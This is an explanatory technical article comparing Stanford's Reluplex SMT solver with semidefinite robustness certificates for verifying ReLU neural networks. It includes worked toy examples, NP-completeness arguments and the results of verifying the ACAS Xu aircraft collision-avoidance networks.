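# Reluplex and semidefinite certificates, two Stanford approaches to verifying neural networks

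## The question both Stanford groups asked

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. In 2017 and 2018, two groups at Stanford University took very different approaches to this problem. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver, a program that takes a network and a property and determines whether any input breaks the property. In *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) computed an upper bound on how much an attacker could reduce a network's accuracy, and trained a network to keep that bound low. Later that year, they published *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), which introduced a tighter bound that is also useful for networks trained in other ways.

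Both groups had adversarial examples in mind. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a network misclassify it, even when a person cannot see the difference. Researchers then proposed defences, but most did not last. Raghunathan and colleagues recount that attackers broke one within five days, and that one team's attacks defeated seven defences published at a single conference in 2018. A proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed would end this cycle for that kind of attack.

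Katz and colleagues also had a practical case, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers had previously tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many tests cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. The general problem remains. In *CSLib*, a talk about a platform for computer-checked proofs, Barrett (2026) listed adversarial inputs and hallucinations as examples of AI's lack of correctness guarantees.

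### A network that looks at two pixels

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Both groups worked mainly with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, x). It leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is *active*) and turns a negative number into zero (the unit is *inactive*). The final layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

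Take an "image" of two grey pixels with brightness p and q, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a network that sorts such images into "blank" and "marked". It has two hidden units:

- z₁ = max(0, p + q − 1)
- z₂ = max(0, p − q)

The score of "marked" is z₁ + z₂, and the score of "blank" is always 0.25. For a uniform mid-grey image, p = q = 0.5, both hidden units are zero and "blank" wins by 0.25. Brightening the left pixel to 0.65 while leaving the right one unchanged raises both hidden units to 0.15, so "marked" scores 0.30 and the label changes to "marked". The brightened image is an adversarial example, though a crude one, because an attacker has only two pixels to change, compared with 784 in an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

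To prove that no adversarial example exists, one must first define which changes count. Both groups used the *l-infinity perturbation ball*, which contains all images in which every pixel lies within ε of its original value. For the two-pixel image, the ball is a square with sides 2ε long, centred on (0.5, 0.5). This definition of an attack is narrow. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that many successful attacks make changes that are plainly visible but look innocent, and that an attacker can reword a text heavily while keeping its meaning. Nobody had a good mathematical model of those attacks, so the ball became the common test case.

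### The worst-case margin

For an image whose correct class is c, the *margin* of a wrong class y is the score of y minus the score of c. The network makes a mistake when some wrong class has a positive margin. The attacker's best result for class y is therefore

ℓ(y) = the maximum of [score of y at x − score of c at x], over all x in the ball.

If ℓ(y) is below zero for every wrong class, no image in the ball fools the network. With ten digits there are nine wrong classes, so each test image requires nine maximisations.

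The two-pixel network has only one wrong class, and the maximum is easy to find by hand. Let the changes to the two pixels be a = p − 0.5 and b = q − 0.5. If both units are active, z₁ + z₂ equals 2a. If only the first is active, the sum is a + b; if only the second is active, it is a − b; and if neither is active, it is zero. Since a and b can each be at most ε in size, the largest value the sum can reach is 2ε. The worst-case margin is therefore 2ε − 0.25, which is negative as long as ε is less than 0.125.

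The calculation worked because two ReLUs give only four combinations of active and inactive, and within each combination everything is linear. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, and each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs.

A cleverer method might avoid most of that enumeration on a particular network, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Half of the proof is simple: if someone hands over a violating input, running the network on it confirms the violation. For the other half they showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for a statement that holds and 0 for one that does not.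 Then

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when the condition is met and 0 when it is not, and it takes a single ReLU to compute. The rest of the network adds up the results and checks that every condition came out as 1. A method that quickly answered every query about every ReLU network would thus solve 3-SAT quickly too, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. The theorem concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, however. It leaves open how hard the networks people actually train are, and whether one could train them to be easier.

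### A query or a bound

One can pose the problem as a yes/no *query*: is there an input in this ball for which some wrong class has a margin of zero or more? The answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") if such an input exists, in which case the solver can produce it, and UNSAT if none exists, which means the property holds. Katz and colleagues put robustness in this form, and their queries can also express other properties that are linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Repeated queries can also find the largest safe radius. In the two-pixel example, the answer is UNSAT at ε = 0.10 and SAT at ε = 0.15, so that radius lies between the two, and a binary search would converge to 0.125.

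The alternative is to compute a number L(y) that is guaranteed to be at least as large as ℓ(y). If L(y) is below zero, then ℓ(y) is too, and the network can never choose the wrong class y. When this holds for every wrong class, the bound is a *certificate* of robustness for that image. Raghunathan and colleagues compute L(y) using a *convex relaxation*, an easier optimisation problem that allows every solution the original allows and some impossible ones, so its maximum may be higher than the true one but never lower.

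A simple relaxation of the two-pixel network encloses each ReLU separately between straight lines. It lets z₁ go up to (p + q − 1)/2 + ε and z₂ up to (p − q)/2 + ε, regardless of the other unit's value. These limits add up to p − 0.5 + 2ε, which is at most 3ε, so the relaxation bounds the margin by 3ε − 0.25, while the true maximum is 2ε − 0.25. Raghunathan and colleagues use this pair of hidden units to show the problem with relaxing ReLUs one at a time. Their semidefinite bounds account for the units jointly.

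| ε | True worst-case margin | Answer to the query | Relaxed upper bound | Result from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 | UNSAT | −0.10 | certificate |
| 0.10 | −0.05 | UNSAT | +0.05 | unknown |
| 0.15 | +0.05 | SAT | +0.20 | unknown |

At ε = 0.10 the network is robust and the relaxation fails to establish it.

A verification method is *sound* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *complete* if it gives a definite answer to every query, given enough time. An *incomplete* method may answer "unknown". Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete. The other group's method, a relaxation, is also sound in theory, because its bound can be too high but never too low, but it is incomplete.

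### What lies below the truth and above it

Attacks approach the same maximum from the other side. The usual one is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts somewhere in the ball, repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most helps a wrong class, and moves the image back into the ball whenever it strays outside. Suppose PGD starts on the two-pixel network with the left pixel at 0.45 and the right at 0.50. Both ReLUs are inactive there, so small changes to the pixels have no effect on the scores and the attack has no direction to follow. It stops with a margin of −0.25. (This is one reason to restart an attack from several random points.) At ε = 0.10 the three values lie as follows:

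```
 attack                              true worst case       relaxation
    o---------+---------+---------+---------o---------|---------o--->
  -0.25                                   -0.05       0       +0.05
```

The margin found by an attack can't exceed the true worst case, because it belongs to an actual image in the ball. The relaxed bound is the maximum over a larger set that includes all those images, so it can't fall below the true worst case. Here, neither value settles whether the ball contains an adversarial image. The attack failed, but that might only mean it was a poor attack, and the relaxed bound is above zero, so it can't rule out an adversarial image.

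Over a whole test set, these values become error rates. The *attack error* is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies under a particular attack, and is a lower bound on the worst-case error. The *certified error* is the share of inputs for which no certificate was obtained, and is an upper bound. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack counts towards both.

Raghunathan and colleagues report both rates for a four-layer network on 1,000 random MNIST test images, with ε = 0.1. PGD caused errors on 9% of the images, and the semidefinite bound left 18% without a certificate, so the worst-case error on those images is between 9% and 18%. For about 90 images, PGD did not cause an error, but the bound could not rule out that a better attack would. Under PGD, the average image in this uncertified group came much closer to being misclassified than the average certified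 image, and Raghunathan and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would succeed on some of the group. That is plausible, but the two rates alone don't establish how much of the gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose bound.

### The two groups

Guy Katz was a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett when they developed Reluplex. Barrett had moved to Stanford from New York University in 2016. According to Stanford's *Clark Barrett* profile, he was an early pioneer of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver decides logical formulas over a theory such as real arithmetic by combining Boolean search with a specialised solver for that theory. Reluplex is a solver of this kind whose theory includes ReLUs. David Dill had long worked on proving hardware, protocols and software correct.

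The other two authors, Mykel Kochenderfer and Kyle Julian, came from aviation. Kochenderfer had worked on collision avoidance at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and according to Stanford's *Mykel Kochenderfer* profile, his early work there led to the ACAS X programme, a new generation of airborne collision-avoidance systems. In 2016 he and Julian, with three co-authors, had explored using a neural network to replace the large lookup table in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. This gave the verification researchers a real network to work on, one whose mistakes would matter. The group posted a preprint in February 2017 and presented *Reluplex* (2017) that July at the Computer Aided Verification (CAV) conference in Heidelberg.

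Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, also at Stanford, published in machine-learning venues. Their first paper, *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*, was released as a preprint in January 2018 and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that year. Their second appeared at NeurIPS 2018. The two Stanford groups knew of each other's work. The first paper describes SMT solvers as answering whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε of an input, which is the yes/no form of the problem it addresses. In it, the three authors thank Katz for supplying experimental results.

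Katz and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the chip maker Intel and thank Neal Suchy of the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments and support. In both their papers, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge awards from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Barrett and Kochenderfer now co-direct the Stanford Center for AI Safety with Grace Gao, according to Stanford's *Our People* page. Katz is on the faculty of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Dill is emeritus at Stanford, and Stanford's *David Dill* profile lists a 2024 CAV Award for Reluplex among his honours.

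Katz and his co-authors took the network as given and wanted a definite answer to every query, even though finding it might take exponential time. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang accepted leaving some queries unanswered to get a bound that convex optimisation can compute and training can reduce.

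## How Reluplex decides whether a network can violate a property

As an SMT solver, Reluplex has a Boolean engine and a theory solver that take turns. The engine uses the formula's "and" and "or" structure to choose which alternatives to assume, and the theory solver checks whether the assumed statements can all be true at once. Suppose a formula requires x ≥ 3 and also requires either x ≤ 1 or x + y = 5. The engine might first assume x ≤ 1. The theory solver reports a conflict with x ≥ 3, so the engine backtracks and assumes x + y = 5 instead. The theory solver then finds the solution x = 3 and y = 2, so the answer is SAT.

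Most of a neural network fits this arrangement. Every weighted sum is a linear equation, and the properties that Katz and colleagues check are also linear conditions. The usual theory solver for linear conditions that must all hold is the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s. Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", extends the simplex method.

### The simplex method

Reluplex needs only the first phase of simplex, which looks for any set of values that meets every condition, and not the later phase that maximises a quantity. The solver keeps a table of equations, the *tableau*, in which each equation expresses one *basic* variable as a weighted sum of *non-basic* variables. Each variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their bounds, and the solver tries to bring them inside.

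The solver has two operations for this. An *update* changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A *pivot* rearranges one equation so that a basic and a non-basic variable trade places, then substitutes the result into the other equations. Pivoting changes no values, but the solver needs it because it can't update a basic variable directly.

A small example has one equation, y = u + v, where u and v must each lie between 0 and 0.2 and y must be at least 0.5. All three variables start at 0, so y is too low. The solver pivots y with u, which gives u = y − v, and updates y to 0.5. Now u is also 0.5, which is too high. The solver pivots u with v, which gives v = y − u, and updates u to 0.2. That leaves v at 0.3, which is also too high. The solver could lower v only by lowering y, which is already at its minimum, or raising u, which is already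 at its maximum, so the answer is UNSAT. The equation v = y − u proves this, because v must be at least 0.3 whenever y and u are within their bounds.

Careless choices of which variables to pivot can make simplex go round in circles. Standard selection rules prevent this, so it always finishes.

### Two linear cases for every ReLU

A ReLU, f = max(0, b), has two linear cases. Either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. The tableau holds only linear equations, so it cannot express the choice between them. One could write this choice as an "or" and give the formula to an ordinary SMT solver. The solver's Boolean engine would then choose a case for every ReLU, and simplex would check the resulting linear problem. If that problem had no solution, the engine would change one of its choices and call simplex again.

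In the worst case, the solver must check all 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems for an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs. A good solver can often rule out many combinations at once and avoid this, but Katz and colleagues report that they and others encountered the worst case in practice. They report a similar problem when each ReLU is encoded with a 0/1 variable for a mixed-integer optimiser. Earlier tools built for neural networks had handled only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

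The plain encoding fixes each ReLU as active or inactive before simplex runs, even though many of those choices may be irrelevant to the query.

### Repairing a ReLU before splitting on it

Katz and colleagues instead made the ReLU part of the theory, so the theory solver handles it directly. They represent each unit by two variables. The *backward* variable b holds the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the *forward* variable f holds the unit's output. The tableau contains all the weighted sums, and a separate list records which variables form a ReLU pair.

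Like simplex, Reluplex allows values to be temporarily out of bounds, but it also allows pairs to temporarily violate f = max(0, b), such as b = 0 with f = 0.5. It can repair such a pair by changing f to max(0, b) or, if f is not negative, by changing b to f. If the variable to be changed is basic, Reluplex pivots first. A repair often pushes another variable out of bounds, which simplex then has to correct.

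The procedure runs as follows:

1. Use simplex to bring every variable within its bounds. If this is impossible, the current branch is UNSAT.
2. If every ReLU pair now agrees, stop with the answer SAT.
3. Otherwise, pick a pair that disagrees and repair it. If the solver has already repaired this pair a set number of times, split on it instead: create one branch in which the ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive.
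4. Return to step 1.

In the experiments the limit was five, which Katz and colleagues found by trial. Repairs take little computation compared with a split, which can double the remaining work. Amir, Wu, Barrett and Katz later summarised the method in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) and noted that the repairs often converge without any split.

### A query that ends in SAT

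The 2017 paper illustrates this with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both weights into the output are 1:

- b₁ = x and f₁ = max(0, b₁)
- b₂ = −x and f₂ = max(0, b₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂

With these weights, the network computes the absolute value |x|, so an input of −0.3 gives an output of 0.3. Katz and colleagues write that the output always equals the input, which is true only when x is zero or positive. The mistake does not affect their example, because the query is whether any x in [0, 1] gives an output y in [0.5, 1], and no x in that range is negative.

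Reluplex puts the three linear equations into the tableau by adding a variable for each one, equal to the difference between its two sides: a₁ = b₁ − x, a₂ = b₂ + x and a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂. Each new variable has 0 as both its lower and upper bound, so the original equation holds exactly when the new variable is within its bounds. All the variables start at 0.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
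|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| Repair the pair by updating b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

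The solver returned SAT, with x = 0.5 as the input. It worked backwards from the required output to this input, using one repair and no splits. The second ReLU needed no repair because f₂ was already 0, the correct value, when b₂ fell to −0.5.

### A query that ends in UNSAT

A property that does hold for this network is that the output stays below 0.5 for every input within 0.4 of zero. To check it, the solver looks for a violation, which would be an x in [−0.4, 0.4] with y ≥ 0.5. No violation exists, because y is |x| and so can't exceed 0.4 in this range.

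The linear conditions alone do not show this. Let x, b₁ and b₂ all be 0, and let f₁ and f₂ each be 0.25. Then y = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, every equation holds, and every variable is within its bounds. Simplex therefore does not report failure, even though both ReLU pairs are wrong.

Repairs do not settle the matter either. As before, the solver raises y and f₁ to 0.5, then raises b₁ to match, and x has to follow. But x may not exceed 0.4, so x and b₁ drop back to 0.4. The solver can lower f₁ to 0.4 as well, but then f₂ has to be 0.1 to keep y at 0.5. By now b₂ is −0.4, so f₂ ought to be 0. Setting it to 0 leaves y short by 0.1, and one of the forward variables has to rise again. The same shortfall of 0.1 keeps turning up in a different place. Once the solver has repaired one of the pairs five times, it splits. Suppose it splits on the first:

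- **Active branch** (b₁ ≥ 0 and f₁ = b₁). Here x is at least 0, so b₂ = −x is at most 0 and f₂ must be 0. The output is x, which is at most 0.4.
- **Inactive branch** (b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0). Here x is at most 0, so b₂ = −x is at least 0 and f₂ = b₂. The output is −x, which is again at most 0.4.

Both branches contradict y ≥ 0.5, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds. The plain encoding has four combinations, but Reluplex needed only two branches because splitting on one ReLU settled the other.

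The refutation works only if each branch constrains both b and f. The splitting rule as printed in 2017 changes only the bound on b. Taken literally, it would leave f₁ and f₂ free to equal 0.25 in every branch, so the solver could never reach UNSAT on this query. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2019) gives both branches in full, with f = 0 in one and f = b in the other. The 2017 completeness proof also needs this form, since it assumes that a ReLU behaves correctly once it has been split. The mistake is in the statement of the rule and is easy to correct.

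### Keeping the number of splits down

The first way to avoid splits is to derive tighter bounds. If a basic variable is a weighted sum of others, their bounds limit its value. To find its largest possible value, the solver sets every variable with a positive weight to its upper bound and every variable with a negative weight to its lower bound. It does the reverse to find the smallest. New bounds can lead to further ones elsewhere in the network.

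A bound can fix the state of a ReLU. In the query above, the solver can derive that b₁ and b₂ both lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so each ReLU could still be active or inactive. If the query had covered only inputs from 0.1 to 0.4, b₁ would be at least 0.1 and b₂ at most −0.1. The first ReLU would then have to be active and the second inactive, leaving the solver with a linear problem.

Tightening takes time, and most simplex programs use it sparingly, but Katz and colleagues judged it worth the time here. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. On the aircraft networks, after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed all the others.

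Tightening may also push a variable's lower bound above its upper bound. The current branch then contains no solution, so the solver can undo its latest split and try the other side. Often it can undo several splits at once. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that is eight splits deep when it finds contradictory bounds that follow from split five. Splits six, seven and eight played no part in the contradiction, so trying their other sides would lead to it again, and the solver can return directly to split five. Without this step, a form of *conflict analysis*, the solver might have to close up to seven more branches for the same reason.

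The solver can also take a shortcut when the bounds on b almost determine whether a ReLU is active. If b lies between −0.001 and 5, for example, the solver can ignore the values below zero and treat the unit as active. Any violating input it then finds is genuine. If it finds none, a violating input might still exist with b below zero, so an UNSAT answer to the narrowed query does not prove that the original query is UNSAT.

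How many splits a query needs also depends on how closely the linear conditions tie f to b beforehand. Bunel and colleagues point out that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, a general scheme in which a program divides a problem into parts and uses a relaxation to discard parts that can't contain a solution. In their account, Reluplex relaxes an undecided ReLU to the conditions f ≥ b, f ≥ 0 and f ≤ u, where u is the largest value b can take. Planet, a solver that Rüdiger Ehlers also published in 2017, replaces the flat upper limit with a sloping one:

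f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l),

where l is the smallest value b can take. Together with f ≥ b and f ≥ 0, this encloses the ReLU in a triangle. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the triangle as the tightest convex polyhedron that contains the function.

On the UNSAT query above, the triangle removes the need to split. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, it gives f₁ ≤ (x + 0.4)/2 and f₂ ≤ (−x + 0.4)/2. Adding these shows that the output is at most 0.4, so one linear problem is enough to refute the query. The flat limit combined with bound tightening would also work. If neither forward variable can exceed 0.4 and their sum must be at least 0.5, then each is at least 0.1. Both ReLUs must then be active, which is impossible because x and −x cannot both be at least 0.1. The solver has to split here only under the rules as printed in 2017.

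Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing all the intermediate bounds after each split makes the relaxation tighter but can take a lot of computation, and that on some problems it is enough to recompute the bounds for some of the layers.

### Soundness, completeness and termination

Katz and colleagues prove soundness separately for the two answers. In the SAT case, the final values satisfy the original equations because updates and pivots preserve them. The values also lie within the original bounds, because the solver only tightens bounds and the values lie within the final ones. The solver returns SAT only when every ReLU pair agrees. The values it returns are therefore those of an actual run of the network.

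To see why an UNSAT answer is correct, suppose that a violating input exists. When the network runs on it, the values of all the variables lie within the initial bounds. Pivots don't exclude these values, because a rearranged equation has the same solutions, and tightening doesn't exclude them, because each new bound follows from the equations and the old bounds. When the solver splits on a ReLU, the value of b is either at least 0 or at most 0, so the values fit at least one of the two branches. Some branch therefore always contains them, and simplex can't report failure there, since failure means that no values within the bounds satisfy the equations. The solver answers UNSAT only after closing every branch, so it can't answer UNSAT when a violating input exists.

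Reluplex is complete, meaning that it always reaches a definite answer. If it split on all n ReLUs, each of the 2ⁿ branches would be a purely linear problem, which simplex can decide. The solver can repair each pair only a limited number of times before splitting on it, and it splits on each ReLU at most once along any branch. Since simplex also finishes each time it runs, the search must end. Without the limit on repairs, the solver could keep repairing pairs in the UNSAT query above forever.

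These proofs apply to rules that use exact arithmetic. The program Katz and colleagues ran used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the proofs do not fully cover its answers.

### Why some networks must be hard

By the completeness argument, Reluplex may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear problems. Because verification is NP-complete, any algorithm is unlikely to avoid such growth on every network. A small 3-SAT instance shows how the construction used to prove NP-completeness works and where the 2017 proof went wrong.

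Take three statements S, T and W, and two conditions: "S or T or W", and "not S, or not T, or W". The network has an input for each statement, s, t and w, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The negation of s is 1 − s. Each condition gets the ReLU expression introduced earlier, 1 − max(0, 1 − sum), where the sum runs over its three terms. After simplification the two conditions become

- g₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − s − t − w)
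- g₂ = 1 − max(0, s + t − w − 1)

and the network outputs g₁ + g₂. The query is whether the output can be 2. The ReLU caps each condition at 1. Without the cap, a condition with three true terms would count as 3 and could make up for another condition that had failed.

| s | t | w | g₁ | g₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

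The first row is a solution, and the second correctly fails. The third row is a problem because a network accepts any real number as input, and ½ is neither true nor false. Setting every input to ½ would meet the conditions of every 3-SAT instance, including those with no solution, because each condition would add up to 1.5. The construction therefore has to force each input to be 0 or 1.

Katz and colleagues tried to do this with an extra piece of network for each input, which computes max(0, ε − s) + max(0, s − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and stated that this happens only when s is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it happens for every s between 0 and 1. At s = ½ both terms are zero, which is within the permitted range, so the extra piece rules out nothing. They replaced it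 with

max(0, ½ − s) + max(0, s − ½) − ½,

and required the result to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs together compute |s − ½|, in the same way that the example network computes |x|, so the expression is zero only at s = 0 and s = 1. At s = ½ it is −½. With this change the reduction works. Katz and colleagues corrected the same error in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper.

The other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP, had a gap as well. The 2017 argument is that a violating input is easy to check by running the network on it. But NP requires evidence that is short as well as easy to check, and an input is a list of real numbers that might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange accepted the theorem but not this argument. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they instead use one bit for each ReLU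 as evidence, indicating whether it is active. Given those bits, the problem reduces to a single linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Their 2022 paper adds that if such a linear program has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits, so the evidence that Katz and colleagues proposed was good enough.

They also found that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Encoding a 3-SAT instance with v statements and m conditions takes only 2v + m ReLUs in one layer.

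The same hardness applies to any sound and complete successor of Reluplex, however well engineered. A convex relaxation avoids this hardness only because it is allowed to return "unknown".

For a particular query, the number of ReLUs that could still be either active or inactive is a more useful guide to the running time, as Sälzer and Lange's proof suggests. If bounds over the input region fix the state of all but 20 ReLUs, there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) linear problems, however large the rest of the network is. The networks built from 3-SAT instances are difficult because every ReLU can be either active or inactive somewhere in the input region. A query about a small ball around one image may leave far fewer ReLUs open than one about a wide range of flight conditions.

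The running time also depends on the answer. The solver can stop a SAT query as soon as it finds one violating input, as it did in the first worked example without any splits, but it must close every branch to return UNSAT. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance but were encouraged that other SAT and SMT solvers, which have the same kind of worst case, often do reasonably well in practice. They had to run Reluplex to find out whether it would do so on networks with 300 ReLUs.

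## What Reluplex proved about aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The aircraft networks were a compressed version of a lookup table. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. Its designers used dynamic programming to score each possible action in each situation by its expected consequences, and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still took up over 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the aim was to run on existing ones, where anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

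A single network with about 600,000 weights could approximate the table in 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, and the aircraft uses only one at a time. Which one it uses depends on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and on τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The 45 networks take up less than 3 MB in total, and using them is slightly faster than using the table.

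Each network that Katz and colleagues tested has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs lead to five outputs, one score per advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3. The lowest score is the best, unlike in the image classifiers.

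In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks allowed a near mid-air collision in about 1.45 of every 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues suggest using Reluplex to get the guarantee that simulations can't provide.

### Eight queries for six solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They picked two of the networks arbitrarily and posed eight simple queries, each asking whether a certain output could reach a certain value. The answer to all eight was SAT, meaning that it could, and each solver had four hours to find it.

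| Solver | Queries solved | Time on the solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs and used exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex, so their disadvantage was partly unrelated to how they searched. Gurobi's logs show that it was quick when it could avoid case splits but otherwise timed out.

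Gurobi might have done better with a different encoding. Katz and colleagues gave it two 0/1 variables per ReLU and a very large constant M, which switches off the conditions for whichever case does not apply. When M is that large, the relaxation Gurobi solves before splitting hardly constrains the ReLU. Setting M from computed bounds on each ReLU would have given Gurobi the much tighter triangle relaxation. Because all eight queries were SAT, the comparison measures how fast each solver finds an example, but not how fast it can prove that none exists.

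### Ten properties

The main experiment tested ten properties the networks should have. Property 3, for example, is that the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To turn this into a query, Katz and colleagues put limits on each input: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, an almost exactly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. A violation is an input within these limits for which no other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

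The times and splits below are totals over all the networks on which the solver finished.

| | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 time-outs | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23 | 372,903 |
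| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Nearby intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 50 | 548,496 |
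| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | time-out | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | SAT | 11 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | UNSAT | 28 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex answered 166 of 171 queries, 130 with UNSAT and 36 with SAT, and timed out on the other five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing in total. The solver stayed far below the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ branches. Its maximum depth of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property, so it left most of the 300 ReLUs unsplit.

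The size of the input region probably explains much of the difference in running time. Reluplex took about five minutes per network on Property 4, which covers a small region. It took two days on one network for Property 6, which allows distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and nearly the full range of speeds. Property 7 covers every input the network can receive, so bounds on the inputs do little to determine which ReLUs are active.

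To limit floating-point errors, the program measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard does not guarantee correct results, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two safe ACAS Xu networks. An engineer can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly simple check for a wrong UNSAT result.

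The ten properties later became a standard benchmark, which *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) still included.

### An input on which the network and the table disagree

Property 8 concerns the network for a previous "weak left" advisory and a τ of 100 seconds. The intruder is anywhere from directly behind the aircraft to 45 degrees to the right of that, and is flying in nearly the same direction. Both aircraft fly at least 600 feet per second. With so much time before they could reach the same altitude, the network should either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict".

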